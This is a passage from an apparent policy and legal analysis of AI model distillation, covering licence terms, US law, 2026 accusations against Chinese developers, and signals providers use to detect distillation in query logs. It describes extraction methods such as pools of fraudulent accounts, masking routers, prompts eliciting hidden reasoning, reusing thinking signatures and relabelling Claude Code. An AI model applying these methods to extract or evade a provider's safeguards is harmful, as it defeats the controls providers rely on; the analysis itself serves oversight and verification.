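DeepSeek released R1 under the permissive MIT License and stated that users may distil the model to train others. Its terms for the hosted service also explicitly permit using the answers for distillation. Alibaba released many of its Qwen models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which is also permissive. For some others, including the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, it requires any developer who distributes a model trained on their outputs to display "Built with Qwen" or "Improved using Qwen" in the documentation.

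Meta's 2023 licence for Llama 2 forbade developers to use the model's output to improve any other large language model. Meta dropped the ban with Llama 3.1 in 2024, and instead asked developers who distribute a model trained on Llama 3.1's outputs to begin that model's name with "Llama".

Some open-weight licences still restrict training on a model's outputs. In a community licence for downloadable models, xAI (2025) forbids users to train general-purpose models on the outputs, except to fine-tune xAI's own models. A developer that downloads such a model can break this rule on its own computers, and xAI would have no log of it.

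Licence terms determine what a provider has reason to look for. DeepSeek permits customers to buy reasoning traces and train on them, so it has no contractual reason to investigate a customer who buys a million. If a treaty restricted such transfers, its verifier could not rely on DeepSeek's existing enforcement to reveal them.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a firm has Claude sort 50,000 old customer complaints into twelve categories, then trains a small model on those labels and runs it in-house. Anthropic's help article *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* lists content categorisation among the permitted uses. But it also prohibits "using Outputs as training targets for models", and the labels are training targets because the small model learns to reproduce them. The article also prohibits customers from training any AI model without written permission.

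The contract supports a more sensible reading, because its test is whether the product competes with Anthropic's, and a complaint sorter does not. With OpenAI's answers, the firm would be safe as long as it kept the classifier to itself. If it sold the classifier, it would lose the exception, but it would breach the agreement only if the classifier competed with an OpenAI product. With Grok's answers, it would need permission in the order form. In each case the log would contain tens of thousands of similar automated requests with very short answers, much like the log of a developer using the teacher model to grade a student model's output.

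A university that publishes a dataset of GPT outputs is harder to classify. In 2023, Stanford researchers released the 52,000 examples, written by an OpenAI model, that they had used to fine-tune a Llama model into Alpaca. They restricted the data and the model to non-commercial use, partly because OpenAI's terms prohibited competing models. Under OpenAI's current business agreement, the university owns the outputs, and publishing them is not the same as developing a model. OpenAI could argue that the university knew what others would do with the data. Anthropic would have a stronger case, because its terms forbid customers to support a third party's attempt to train a competing model.

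The developer that downloads the dataset and trains on it may never have opened an account with the provider, in which case the provider's log shows only the university's account. If it never accepted the terms, the developer cannot breach them, even if its model competes directly with the teacher. At most, it might be liable for inducing someone else's breach, normally only if it knew of the contract and meant to disrupt it. If the university's licence forbids commercial use, the university may have a claim, but the provider probably does not.

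Developers also buy records of other people's conversations with American models, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Those people may have been legitimate users. To cover these transfers, a rule would have to apply to the training itself, whatever the source of the data.

### What the law adds to the contract

A provider that proves a breach of contract may recover little. Anthropic's terms cap either side's liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and exclude lost profits. They make an exception for the duty to cover claims by outsiders, but not for training a competing model. A developer that paid $80,000 for answers in that period and trained a successful rival to Claude would owe Anthropic at most $80,000 under the contract. The cap applies only as far as the law permits,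 and California law does not let a party use a contract to avoid liability for its own fraud, so a developer that used false accounts might lose the cap's protection. OpenAI's terms protect it better, because customers who breach the restrictions on use can be liable for lost profits, and the liability cap does not apply to wilful misconduct.

Both companies send most disputes to arbitration, which is usually private, although they can ask a court to order a stop to the conduct. Even if an arbitrator accepted a log as proof, the log might never become public, and another government would learn little from the result. Both companies can also suspend an account, which is much faster because it doesn't require a ruling.

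Copyright gives providers little help. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that copyright requires a human author and that prompts alone do not make a user the author of what a model generates, so many answers may have no copyright owner. In 2023, the Beijing Internet Court recognised copyright in an image made with an AI system, but gave it to the user who had written the prompts. Where an answer does have an owner, the provider has usually transferred its own rights to the customer. Anthropic transfers its rights only to customers who comply with its terms, so it could argue that it kept them when a customer broke those terms, but it would first have to show that it had rights in the answers.

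Copyright law can weaken a contract claim. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in California dismissed X's claims against a company that copied and sold public posts. He held that X was trying to use its terms to create a private copyright system that conflicted with the federal one. The posts belonged to X's users, much as a model's answers belong to its customers. But another court might well decide differently about a model's answers, because Bright Data collected posts that anyone could see, while an API provider generates answers for the customer who buys them.

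The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, applies to people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone entitled to obtain information does not exceed their access by obtaining it for an improper purpose. A paying customer who secretly trains a model on the answers would therefore probably not violate the Act. A developer that returns under false names after a ban is in a weaker position. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that breaking a website's terms does not by itself violate the Act, but that Power Ventures acted without authorisation when it kept accessing Facebook after being told in writing to stop. Records of bans and of later accounts linked to the same customer would be useful evidence in such a case.

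Trade-secret law fits ordinary answers poorly, since a provider sells them to anyone who pays. American law also allows people to learn a secret by reverse engineering a product, though not by misrepresentation. Hidden reasoning traces are better candidates for protection because providers try to withhold them. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), another appeals court held that a collection of insurance quotes could be a trade secret even though the public could look up each quote online. It also held that copying a large part of the collection with automated software could be improper. A provider could argue by analogy that millions of answers reveal something that no single answer does. However, Compulife sells software for comparing life-insurance quotes and already had a database of insurers' premium rates, whereas a teacher generates most of its answers only on request.

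Distillation differs from conventional theft such as the Linwei Ding case, which Mahmood (2026) describes in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, testimony to a House committee on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets for taking more than 2,000 pages of confidential material. Prosecutors could point to specific documents that Ding had no right to take. In a distillation case, the provider itself would have given the defendant each answer, and the dispute would be about what the defendant did with those answers.

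Mahmood calls the distilled outputs "stolen", but the rules he says were broken are the companies' terms of service. He also acknowledges that companies want to keep allowing some distillation, which makes the terms harder to enforce. A foreign government could accept all the facts in his account and still deny that anyone had broken a law.

### American measures in 2026

In April 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, published a memo accusing foreign actors, principally in China, of industrial-scale distillation. He alleged that they used tens of thousands of proxy accounts and manipulated models into revealing proprietary information. According to ASIS International, the government planned to share information about such attempts with American AI companies, help the companies coordinate, develop best practices with them, and explore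 ways to hold foreign actors accountable.

These plans for cooperation do not make distillation an offence, but they could improve the evidence. A developer that spreads its purchases over several providers leaves only part of the record with each, and the providers might be able to combine those parts if they shared information.

A week earlier, the House committee whose investigators examined the resale market had published its report. The committee recommended legislation to increase civil and criminal penalties, arguing that companies treated the existing ones as a tolerable cost of doing business. Tom's Hardware reported in September 2026 that there had been efforts to sanction companies that engage in malicious distillation, but no official proposal yet. By then, CISA had issued recommendations to help American developers detect and prevent malicious distillation. China rejected the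 accusations and threatened countermeasures if the United States used them as a pretext to contain Chinese AI.

The president might not need a new law to impose sanctions. An act that took effect in January 2023 lets the president sanction foreign persons for significant theft of American trade secrets, but the government would have to treat distillation as such theft. OpenAI also forbids customers to use its services for the benefit of anyone on the main American sanctions and export-control lists. If the government added a Chinese developer to one of those lists, the developer's subsidiaries and resellers could not lawfully buy answers for it, even for purposes unrelated to training.

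### The objection that providers did the same

AI companies trained their models on other people's work, often without permission. Tom's Hardware points to pirated books and scraped articles, and cites a South China Morning Post report that Thinking Machines, an American company, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and other models to generate early training data for its Inkling model. The charge has some legal basis. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a suit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

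Providers can reply that the two kinds of copying differ in law. The judge in the authors' case ruled that training on books was fair use, which copyright law permits without the owner's consent, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. He found the training highly transformative. A student model may also replace its teacher in the market, whereas a language model does not replace a novel. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (2025), another judge rejected a fair-use defence from a company that had used a competitor's legal summaries to build its own competing research tool. A distiller with an account has also agreed not to train a competitor, while most authors have no agreement with the AI companies.

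The reply is strong against a customer who opened an account, but weaker against a developer that found the answers online, since that developer can say, as the AI companies did, that it learned from material already in circulation. The reply also doesn't justify the rule itself. A provider that relied on a broad right to learn from other people's text now uses contracts to deny its customers a similar right. That may be lawful, but a foreign government has little reason to accept it as a neutral principle.

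The providers' conduct matters when governments negotiate a rule, because the Chinese side can ask for one that also covers American companies' training data. American negotiators would then have to give a reason for restricting distillation other than protecting the companies' investment. The providers' conduct doesn't affect verification of whether a transfer took place.

### From a business rule to an arms-control rule

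In its help article, Anthropic gives a commercial reason and a safety reason for its restriction. It does not want customers to use its investment to build direct competitors. It also says that a model trained on Claude's outputs would lack Anthropic's safety measures, and that Anthropic could not monitor how people used the model.

An arms-control rule would presumably target dangerous capabilities, but the contract restricts competition. A rival that distilled Claude into a harmless chatbot for writing poems would breach the terms. A firm that used Claude's analyses to train a narrow tool for finding weaknesses in software might not be competing with Anthropic at all, although the clauses on harmful use could still apply. A government worried about cyberattacks would care far more about the software tool than the chatbot.

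Anthropic's terms bind the customer, and Anthropic can waive them by approving a use or change them on 30 days' notice. An agreement between states would have to bind governments, which would be responsible for the developers under their jurisdiction, including those that never opened an account with a foreign provider. It could not allow a company to sell an exemption. If the agreement restricted transfers of a dangerous ability, the states would also have to decide whether a developer may distil that ability from its own model or from an open-weight one, neither of which would breach Anthropic's terms.

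The negotiators would then have to define which transfers count. The providers' clauses set no minimum, so in principle a single answer used to train a competing model is a breach. An agreement with no minimum would cover far too much, but a minimum based on the number of exchanges would miss a small, well-chosen set like the one used to train s1. A minimum based on the resulting ability would fit the agreement's purpose better, but it would require tests of the student model, which the provider's log cannot provide.

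## The allegations against Chinese developers and the evidence offered

Since January 2025, American companies and agencies have accused at least eight Chinese developers of distilling American models without permission. Most of the evidence they cite comes from providers' records. The accusations therefore show how well premises 3 and 4 hold in practice, when a provider has to identify suspicious queries in its traffic and link them to a developer and a trained model.

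### OpenAI's suspicions about DeepSeek in 2025

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. Shortly afterwards, OpenAI and its partner Microsoft began investigating whether DeepSeek had obtained OpenAI's data without authorisation, according to a Bloomberg article in the Taipei Times. Bloomberg reported at the time that Microsoft's security researchers saw people they believed to be linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in the autumn of 2024. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, told Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" of distillation. Neither company published its evidence or said how many accounts or queries were involved.

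In April 2025 the House Select Committee on China published a report that called it highly likely that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation. OpenAI had told the committee that DeepSeek employees got around its safeguards to extract reasoning and used its models to grade answers and to filter and transform training data. This account was more specific than the January claims because it described tasks that OpenAI could have identified from the stored text of the exchanges. But the committee published only OpenAI's summary, without the exchanges.

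Later that year, in the peer-reviewed version of its R1 paper, DeepSeek denied that it had deliberately added OpenAI's answers to V3's pretraining data and credited R1's reasoning traces to its own models. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because employees can use a rival's model to grade answers or run experiments without any of its text entering R1's training data. OpenAI's records could show only what the employees requested.

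### Three accusations in February 2026

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent the same committee a memo alleging that DeepSeek was still distilling American models to train R1's successor. According to the Taipei Times, an internal review suggested that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached OpenAI's models through third-party routers that masked the source of the requests. OpenAI also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically, and it pointed to networks of unauthorised resellers. Writing such code is normal, since APIs are meant to be used by programs. The masking is more incriminating, although anyone in China who wants to use OpenAI's models for ordinary work also has to hide their location. The newspaper's account of the memo gives no number of exchanges and no reply from DeepSeek.

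Accusations like these tend to become more definite as other people repeat them. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, covered the memo in a brief, *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026). The brief states that OpenAI and Microsoft claimed in January 2025 that R1 was partly trained on ChatGPT, whereas Bloomberg described an investigation into whether DeepSeek had taken data. The brief also mentions possible efforts to override ChatGPT's safeguards on chemical and biological weapons. In Bloomberg's summary, OpenAI says instead that safeguards often disappear when someone copies a model's capabilities.

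That month, Google's threat-intelligence group also reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts designed to make Gemini write out its full reasoning. The prompts included an instruction to reason in the language of the user's question. Google inferred from this instruction and the breadth of the questions that the sender wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google said its systems had recognised the attack in real time. The number of prompts is large enough to matter, since s1 needed only 59,000 requests. But Google did not name a developer, so its report supports premise 3 but does not bear on premise 4.

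Anthropic's post of 23 February was the first to both name the developers and give figures. It attributed more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in total. That averages about 690 exchanges per account, which many honest software developers would exceed. But use was uneven. Anthropic says Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, so they must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each. The content of the requests also offered clues about what the customer was building. DeepSeek's included asking Claude for inoffensive alternatives to politically sensitive questions, for example about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted these to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics.

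### How Anthropic ties accounts to a company

Anthropic first has to work out which accounts belong together. In DeepSeek's case, it cites identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and coordinated timing, which suggested that somebody was spreading requests over many accounts to get more answers and avoid notice. In a later case, the accounts all used one fixed prompt to extract Claude's reasoning, which allowed Anthropic to treat their traffic as a single operation, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). Such evidence can be strong, because thousands of unrelated customers are unlikely to add the same unusual instruction to every request. But it shows only that the accounts have a common operator, who could be a reseller.

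Anthropic uses network addresses and request metadata to identify the organisation behind the requests. An address points to a developer if it belongs to the developer's office, but not if it belongs to a relay. The metadata appears to have been more useful. Anthropic says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers, and that metadata in Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. It does not say which fields matched. In some cases, other companies had seen the same operators on their own platforms, which is the nearest thing to independent confirmation in the post.

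A match with a named employee is much more specific than a network address. But it doesn't show whether the employee was collecting training data for the company or using Claude for everyday programming, which has to be judged from the content and volume of the requests. Somebody could also deliberately put another person's details into a request. Anthropic has a good reason not to reveal which fields it used, since operators would then remove or fake them, but without them an outsider cannot judge how good the match was.

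The MiniMax case is the one best linked to a particular model. Anthropic noticed the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and checked the timing of the traffic against the company's public product roadmap. A suspicion formed before a launch is better evidence than one formed afterwards, because the launch could disprove it. But Anthropic published its account only later, so readers have to take its word for the order of events.

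When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This is consistent with an effort to copy the best available model, but many honest customers also switch quickly when a better model appears.

### Alibaba and the larger totals of 2026

On 10 June 2026, Anthropic sent a letter about Alibaba to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. Anthropic alleged that operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. It called this the largest known attack of its kind on the company, Freifeld reported for Reuters in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026).

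Three months later the total was far higher. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which Exame dates to 10 September, attributes campaigns to seven Chinese companies and gives counts for five of them.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Accounts mentioned | Alleged uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in a first pool; over 3,500 at the peak | Reasoning traces to train Qwen models; help with AI research |
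| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 during one ten-day period | Answering Kimi customers; reasoning traces |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | None given | Answering DeepSeek customers; reasoning traces |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 during ten days | Cleaning reasoning traces; grading; writing tasks |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | Replaying customers' conversations to produce training data |

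The five add up to about 190 million exchanges, and the February post adds another 16 million. The phrase the agencies used in September, "millions of exchanges", seems cautious by comparison.

Anthropic does not reconcile its two figures for Alibaba. The first averages 640,000 exchanges a day over 45 days. Even if the second figure includes all 28.8 million of those exchanges, at least 122 million remain for the 56 days after 5 June, or about 2.2 million a day. The traffic may have more than tripled after Anthropic complained to the Senate, which would mean that its bans did little to slow Alibaba for weeks. Anthropic says that Alibaba moved quickly to a second pool of accounts when it lost the first. Alternatively, Anthropic may have later found earlier traffic that it had missed, in which case a verifier who relied on the June count would have seriously underestimated the campaign.

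Lambert thought that 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model, but the new figure of 12.1 million in two weeks is about 80 times as many. Not all of these exchanges were training data, though. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek and Moonshot secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them. Moonshot allegedly forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. At that rate, forwarding would account for fewer than 3 million of its 23 million exchanges over three months, but Anthropic describes those ten days as only one instance of forwarding.

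The same two companies allegedly recovered reasoning that Anthropic tries to hide. Claude returns a coded reference to its reasoning, called a thinking signature, so that Anthropic's servers can look up the full text later in the same conversation. Operators allegedly saved the signature, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into the full text. An honest customer would have little reason to do this, so reusing signatures across sessions should be far easier to recognise as extraction than a request for data analysis.

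The cases of Zhipu and Xiaomi look less like simple purchases of answers. According to Anthropic, Zhipu used Claude to clean up reasoning traces it had already captured, in 770,609 exchanges over ten days. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu also collected solutions to hacking exercises from another American company's model and had Claude grade them. Xiaomi replayed conversations between its customers and its own MiMo models. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi extended a free trial of MiMo partly to collect such conversations, because most of the traffic to Claude began just as the trial was ending. That is a guess based on timing, and Xiaomi may have extended the trial simply to win customers.

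A query log generally cannot show whether a customer trained on the answers, but SenseTime's case is an exception. Anthropic says SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to start and monitor training runs. The log of that work would show what SenseTime did with its data, some of which it had bought from vendors who had recorded other people's conversations with Claude. A developer could avoid leaving this evidence by using a different model for that work. Anthropic does not explain how it knows that Alibaba trained Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 on Claude's reasoning. It may have learned this from similar logs if Alibaba's engineers also used Claude to build their training software, as Anthropic says they did for other parts of their research.

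The seventh company, MiniMax, allegedly set up a relay through a shell company that sells access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic infers from this that MiniMax wanted to collect customers' exchanges with those models.

OpenAI has since made its own accusation that names a developer. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had disrupted the campaign to extract protected reasoning from its models, whose earliest activity dates from July 2026. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, which is a narrower claim than saying that Moonshot ran it.

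### The advisory of September 2026

The US government first made the accusation in general terms. The Kratsios memo of April 2026 said the government "has information indicating" industrial-scale campaigns, but the passage quoted by PC Gamer does not identify that information. The State Department also instructed its diplomats to warn other countries about models distilled from American ones and prepare for possible further action, according to GMA Network's *US State Dept orders global warning about alleged China AI thefts*.

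In their advisory of 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They say that Alibaba distilled Claude models and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve skills such as software engineering and customer-service dialogue. They also allege that StepFun used nine American models for its Step 4 model between late 2025 and early 2026, and that Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026.

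The agencies accuse MiniMax of different kinds of conduct. They say that it distilled Claude and Gemini models to improve its M2 model, and that its staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write and analyse the company's software. The second is ordinary use of a programming assistant, although Anthropic does not serve MiniMax. MiniMax also allegedly inserted instructions telling Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product. This might help to produce training data in which the student model names itself correctly, or it might just be a way to sell Claude under another name.

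The agencies support each accusation with a list of models and skills, and they recommend that providers look for certain signs of distillation. But they do not say whether their knowledge of the companies comes from providers' logs, intelligence or both. If they mostly passed on what Anthropic and OpenAI told them, the advisory adds the agencies' endorsement but no second source. StepFun is a partial exception, because the agencies say it distilled four Claude models but it is not among the seven companies in Anthropic's September report.

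### Dates and names that do not fit

Most of the twelve models on the agencies' DeepSeek list, including GPT-5, did not exist when DeepSeek first released R1 or V3. But DeepSeek later published updated versions, including a final update of R1 on 28 May 2025. Comparing release dates can show whether those updates explain the list.

| Model on the DeepSeek list | Public release | Available before the first R1? | Available before R1's last update? |
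|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GPT-4o | 2023, 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | March and April 2025 | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | No | By six days |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | August 2025 | No | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | No | No |

The remaining two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", are not OpenAI product names. The agencies may mean GPT-4o mini, from 2024, or the small versions of GPT-4.1, from April 2025.

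Some models on the list could have contributed to later DeepSeek versions, Claude 3.7 and the Gemini previews to the R1 update of May 2025, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to V3.2, released in December 2025. But three of the listed models came out in August and September, so nobody could have distilled them by mid-2025. The most charitable reading is that DeepSeek's campaign continued until late 2025 and the agencies gave the wrong end date.

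Even on that reading, the list provides little evidence about the first R1, the model that caused the controversy. Of the models listed, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps a smaller OpenAI model were available in time. The list omits o1, the OpenAI reasoning model that was on sale before R1 and whose hidden reasoning would have been the most obvious target. The agencies may have other evidence about R1, but the list does not support the suspicion that DeepSeek copied R1's reasoning from o1.

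The claim about MiniMax has a similar timing problem, but it is easier to resolve. MiniMax released M2 in October 2025 and Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November, so Gemini 3 Pro could not have improved the original M2. It could have improved M2.1, which MiniMax released in December, still within the agencies' "late 2025".

Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. If Moonshot ran the model on its own machines, OpenAI would have no record of its use, and the agencies must have learned of it another way, perhaps from a document or software that mentioned the model. Alternatively, another company might have hosted the model and kept a log. Evidence from outside the provider's log could confirm what the log suggests, but the agencies do not say they have any. The list also includes one model twice, since "Nano Banana"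 is Google's nickname for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image.

The release dates partly support Lambert's doubts about the agencies' claim that Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic dated Fable 5's system card 9 June 2026, and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation by Georgetown University's CSET. Moonshot would have had a little over five weeks to collect the data, train on it and test the result, which is enough time for a late round of fine-tuning but not for the main training.

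The agencies' claim about Fable is harder to accept because Anthropic, which has the most direct record of the model's use, does not publicly support it. In a report published two days after the advisory, Anthropic writes that only one distillation case involved models of the Fable or Mythos class. The only attempt on Fable it describes is by Zhipu, which gave up because of the safeguards. Anthropic says that Moonshot sent the vast majority of the forwarded requests to Opus, an older line of Claude models. However, Anthropic presents its cases as examples, not a complete list, and Moonshot might have reached Fable through a cloud company whose records only the agencies saw.

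SCSP's total of at least 44.8 million exchanges for four companies is 550,000 lower than the sum of its company figures, 45.35 million, because of rounding. Anthropic's February post rounded its total down to 16 million, and adding 28.8 million for Alibaba gives 44.8 million. SCSP's total of about 49,000 accounts is likewise the sum of 24,000 and 25,000. SCSP acknowledges the mismatch in the exchange figures and describes all the figures as a provider's allegations that nobody has independently verified.

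The mistakes in the advisory look like the work of somebody who compiled model names from several sources without checking the dates, and they do not show that the campaigns were invented. They still matter to a government deciding how much to trust the document, because the government cannot check the records to see which entry is wrong.

None of the accusers appears to have published raw logs. Anthropic's February post includes only one prompt, which is an approximation. Its September report describes techniques and totals, but not the addresses or account identifiers behind them. The same report lists web domains, a network address and mobile app names for a fraudulent dating service, so that other companies can look for them, but it lists nothing comparable for the distillation cases. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other AI companies and the authorities, so some outsiders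 have presumably checked parts of its work, but their findings are not public.

### What the accused companies and Beijing replied

The companies have said little. AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to a reporter's questions about the advisory. In July, Moonshot had already told a Chinese newspaper, National Business Daily, that K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture, though it could also have used some distillation. SCSP notes that Alibaba denied a separate allegation about supplying processors.

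The Chinese government has answered more fully. PC Gamer reported that its embassy in Washington called the April memo "pure slander". In July, the Ministry of Commerce responded to accusations about K3. According to CSET, it flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while also arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries.

Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry took the same position in a statement on 9 September. The ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, and described distillation as a neutral and common technique. It was both disputing the facts and arguing that the conduct would be acceptable even if it had happened. It did not answer particular claims about accounts, dates or employees. According to Xinhua's *商务部回应美发布中国人工智能企业对美蒸馏活动相关网络安全公告* (2026),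 it also called American providers' regional restrictions unfair contract terms.

China's Ministry of Commerce has countered that American companies distil Chinese models. In July it said only that this was its understanding. By September it was saying that American companies had disclosed the practice in their own reports on model development, though it named none of them. Thinking Machines' reported use of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 is at least one example. But Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights for anyone to use, whereas the Chinese companies allegedly used false names and stolen payment cards to obtain something that the seller had refused them. The countercharge is therefore a good answer to the claim that distillation is itself an attack, but it does little to answer the specific allegations.

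In private, Chinese officials were somewhat more flexible. When American officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese side made no concrete commitment, according to an American official quoted in a Reuters investigation carried by Khaleej Times, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

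### Evidence from outside the providers

Reuters also found evidence that does not depend on providers' claims, in a review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. These describe researchers using American models to produce answers and computer code, companies building software to automate the process, and workers preparing the material to train smaller models. Beijing also encourages distillation as a way to bring cheap AI into manufacturing. This is strong evidence that Chinese organisations distil American models. It does not confirm that any particular company ran the campaigns that Anthropic describes, and distilling a small model for a factory is very different from copying Claude's abilities.

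The effects of stronger safeguards against distillation provide some further evidence. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026 but fell behind schedule. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that an unnamed source told Reuters this was partly because the safeguards were increasingly effective. If that is right, Z.AI depended on American outputs enough for their loss to delay a major model. However, this explanation comes from one anonymous person, and new American restrictions on overseas computing took effect the same month. Z.AI also released GLM-5.4, which it says performs as well as models several times its size. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, told VOA that he expects such safeguards to affect the later training of intermediate releases, while limits on computing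 would more strongly constrain the large pretraining runs behind flagship models.

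## Telling distillation from ordinary use in query logs

Premise 3 is that a provider can recognise distillation in its logs without also flagging many honest customers. Anthropic and OpenAI say they already do this, but neither has published its methods in enough detail for others to test them. Outside researchers have published methods and error rates, but they had no confirmed campaigns to work with, so they planted simulated ones in ordinary traffic. Providers and researchers look for much the same signals: what the requests contain, how many there are, and whether accounts act together.

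### What the requests contain

Anthropic says the prompts in a distillation campaign are typically highly repetitive, concentrated in a few areas, and closely matched to what is most valuable for training. It treats even a harmless-looking data-analyst prompt as a sign of distillation when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

Repetition alone shows only that software wrote the requests. A shop with a customer-service chatbot sends the same page of instructions with every customer's question. Everyone who uses the same open-source programming assistant sends its built-in prompt, so an identical template across thousands of unrelated accounts may only mean that a tool is popular. A provider can check by searching public software for the template. If no public tool contains it, the match between accounts is much better evidence of distillation.

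Requests for step-by-step reasoning are also ambiguous evidence of distillation. Anthropic has built a detector for prompts that try to elicit such reasoning for use as training data, but teachers and auditors also want models to show their reasoning. Reuse of thinking signatures across sessions is stronger evidence, but a distiller that only needs the visible answers doesn't need to try this.

A narrow range of topics distinguishes a focused distillation campaign from the average user, but not from a specialised business such as a hospital software company, which will ask mostly about medicine. A distiller that wants a broad data set also has no reason to stay on one topic.

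### Volume and the advisory's indicators

Large purchases of model output are common. When Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of making 16 million exchanges, Lambert replied in Interconnects that such numbers were "just scratching the surface" of the synthetic data that customers generate through American APIs. The alleged total has since grown more than tenfold, but a provider that looked into every customer with a million exchanges would spend much of its time investigating honest companies.

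The September 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI therefore recommends that providers compare volume with the kind of account that produces it, watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and individual subscriptions that carry as much traffic as a whole company. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* summarises further indicators, including round-the-clock use and sudden changes in identifying metadata. All of these indicators also have innocent explanations.

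| Indicator in the advisory | Why a distiller might cause it | Who else might cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Use around the clock, without idle periods | Scripts collect answers day and night | A company with customers in many time zones; coding agents left running overnight |
| Unusual ratio of subscription use to API use | Teams share fixed-price subscriptions instead of paying by the token | An individual who relies heavily on a programming assistant |
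| New subscription quickly at its maximum | The operator has replaced a banned account | A customer who has moved finished software over from another provider |
| Company-scale traffic on one subscription | Many workers use the same login | A small firm that shares a login to save money |
| Coordinated behaviour across a pool of accounts | The operator spreads requests to avoid limits | A company with a separate account for each department |
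| Sudden change in identifying metadata | Requests have switched to another route | A new office network or a software update |

Most of these indicators point to automation, account sharing or resale, none of which proves distillation. A relay that sells Claude to ordinary programmers in China would show nearly all of these indicators. Anthropic describes one relay network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with other customers' unrelated requests. After identifying such a network, the provider would still have to work out which exchanges were for training.

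The volume indicators also miss small transfers. The 59,000 requests behind s1 would come to 590 per account if spread over 100 accounts, which a busy office worker might make in a few months.

### From single accounts to whole streams of traffic

Research on this problem began before large language models were sold commercially. *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (2017) proposed a monitor that estimated how much of a hosted model one customer, or several working together, could have reconstructed from the answers they had received.

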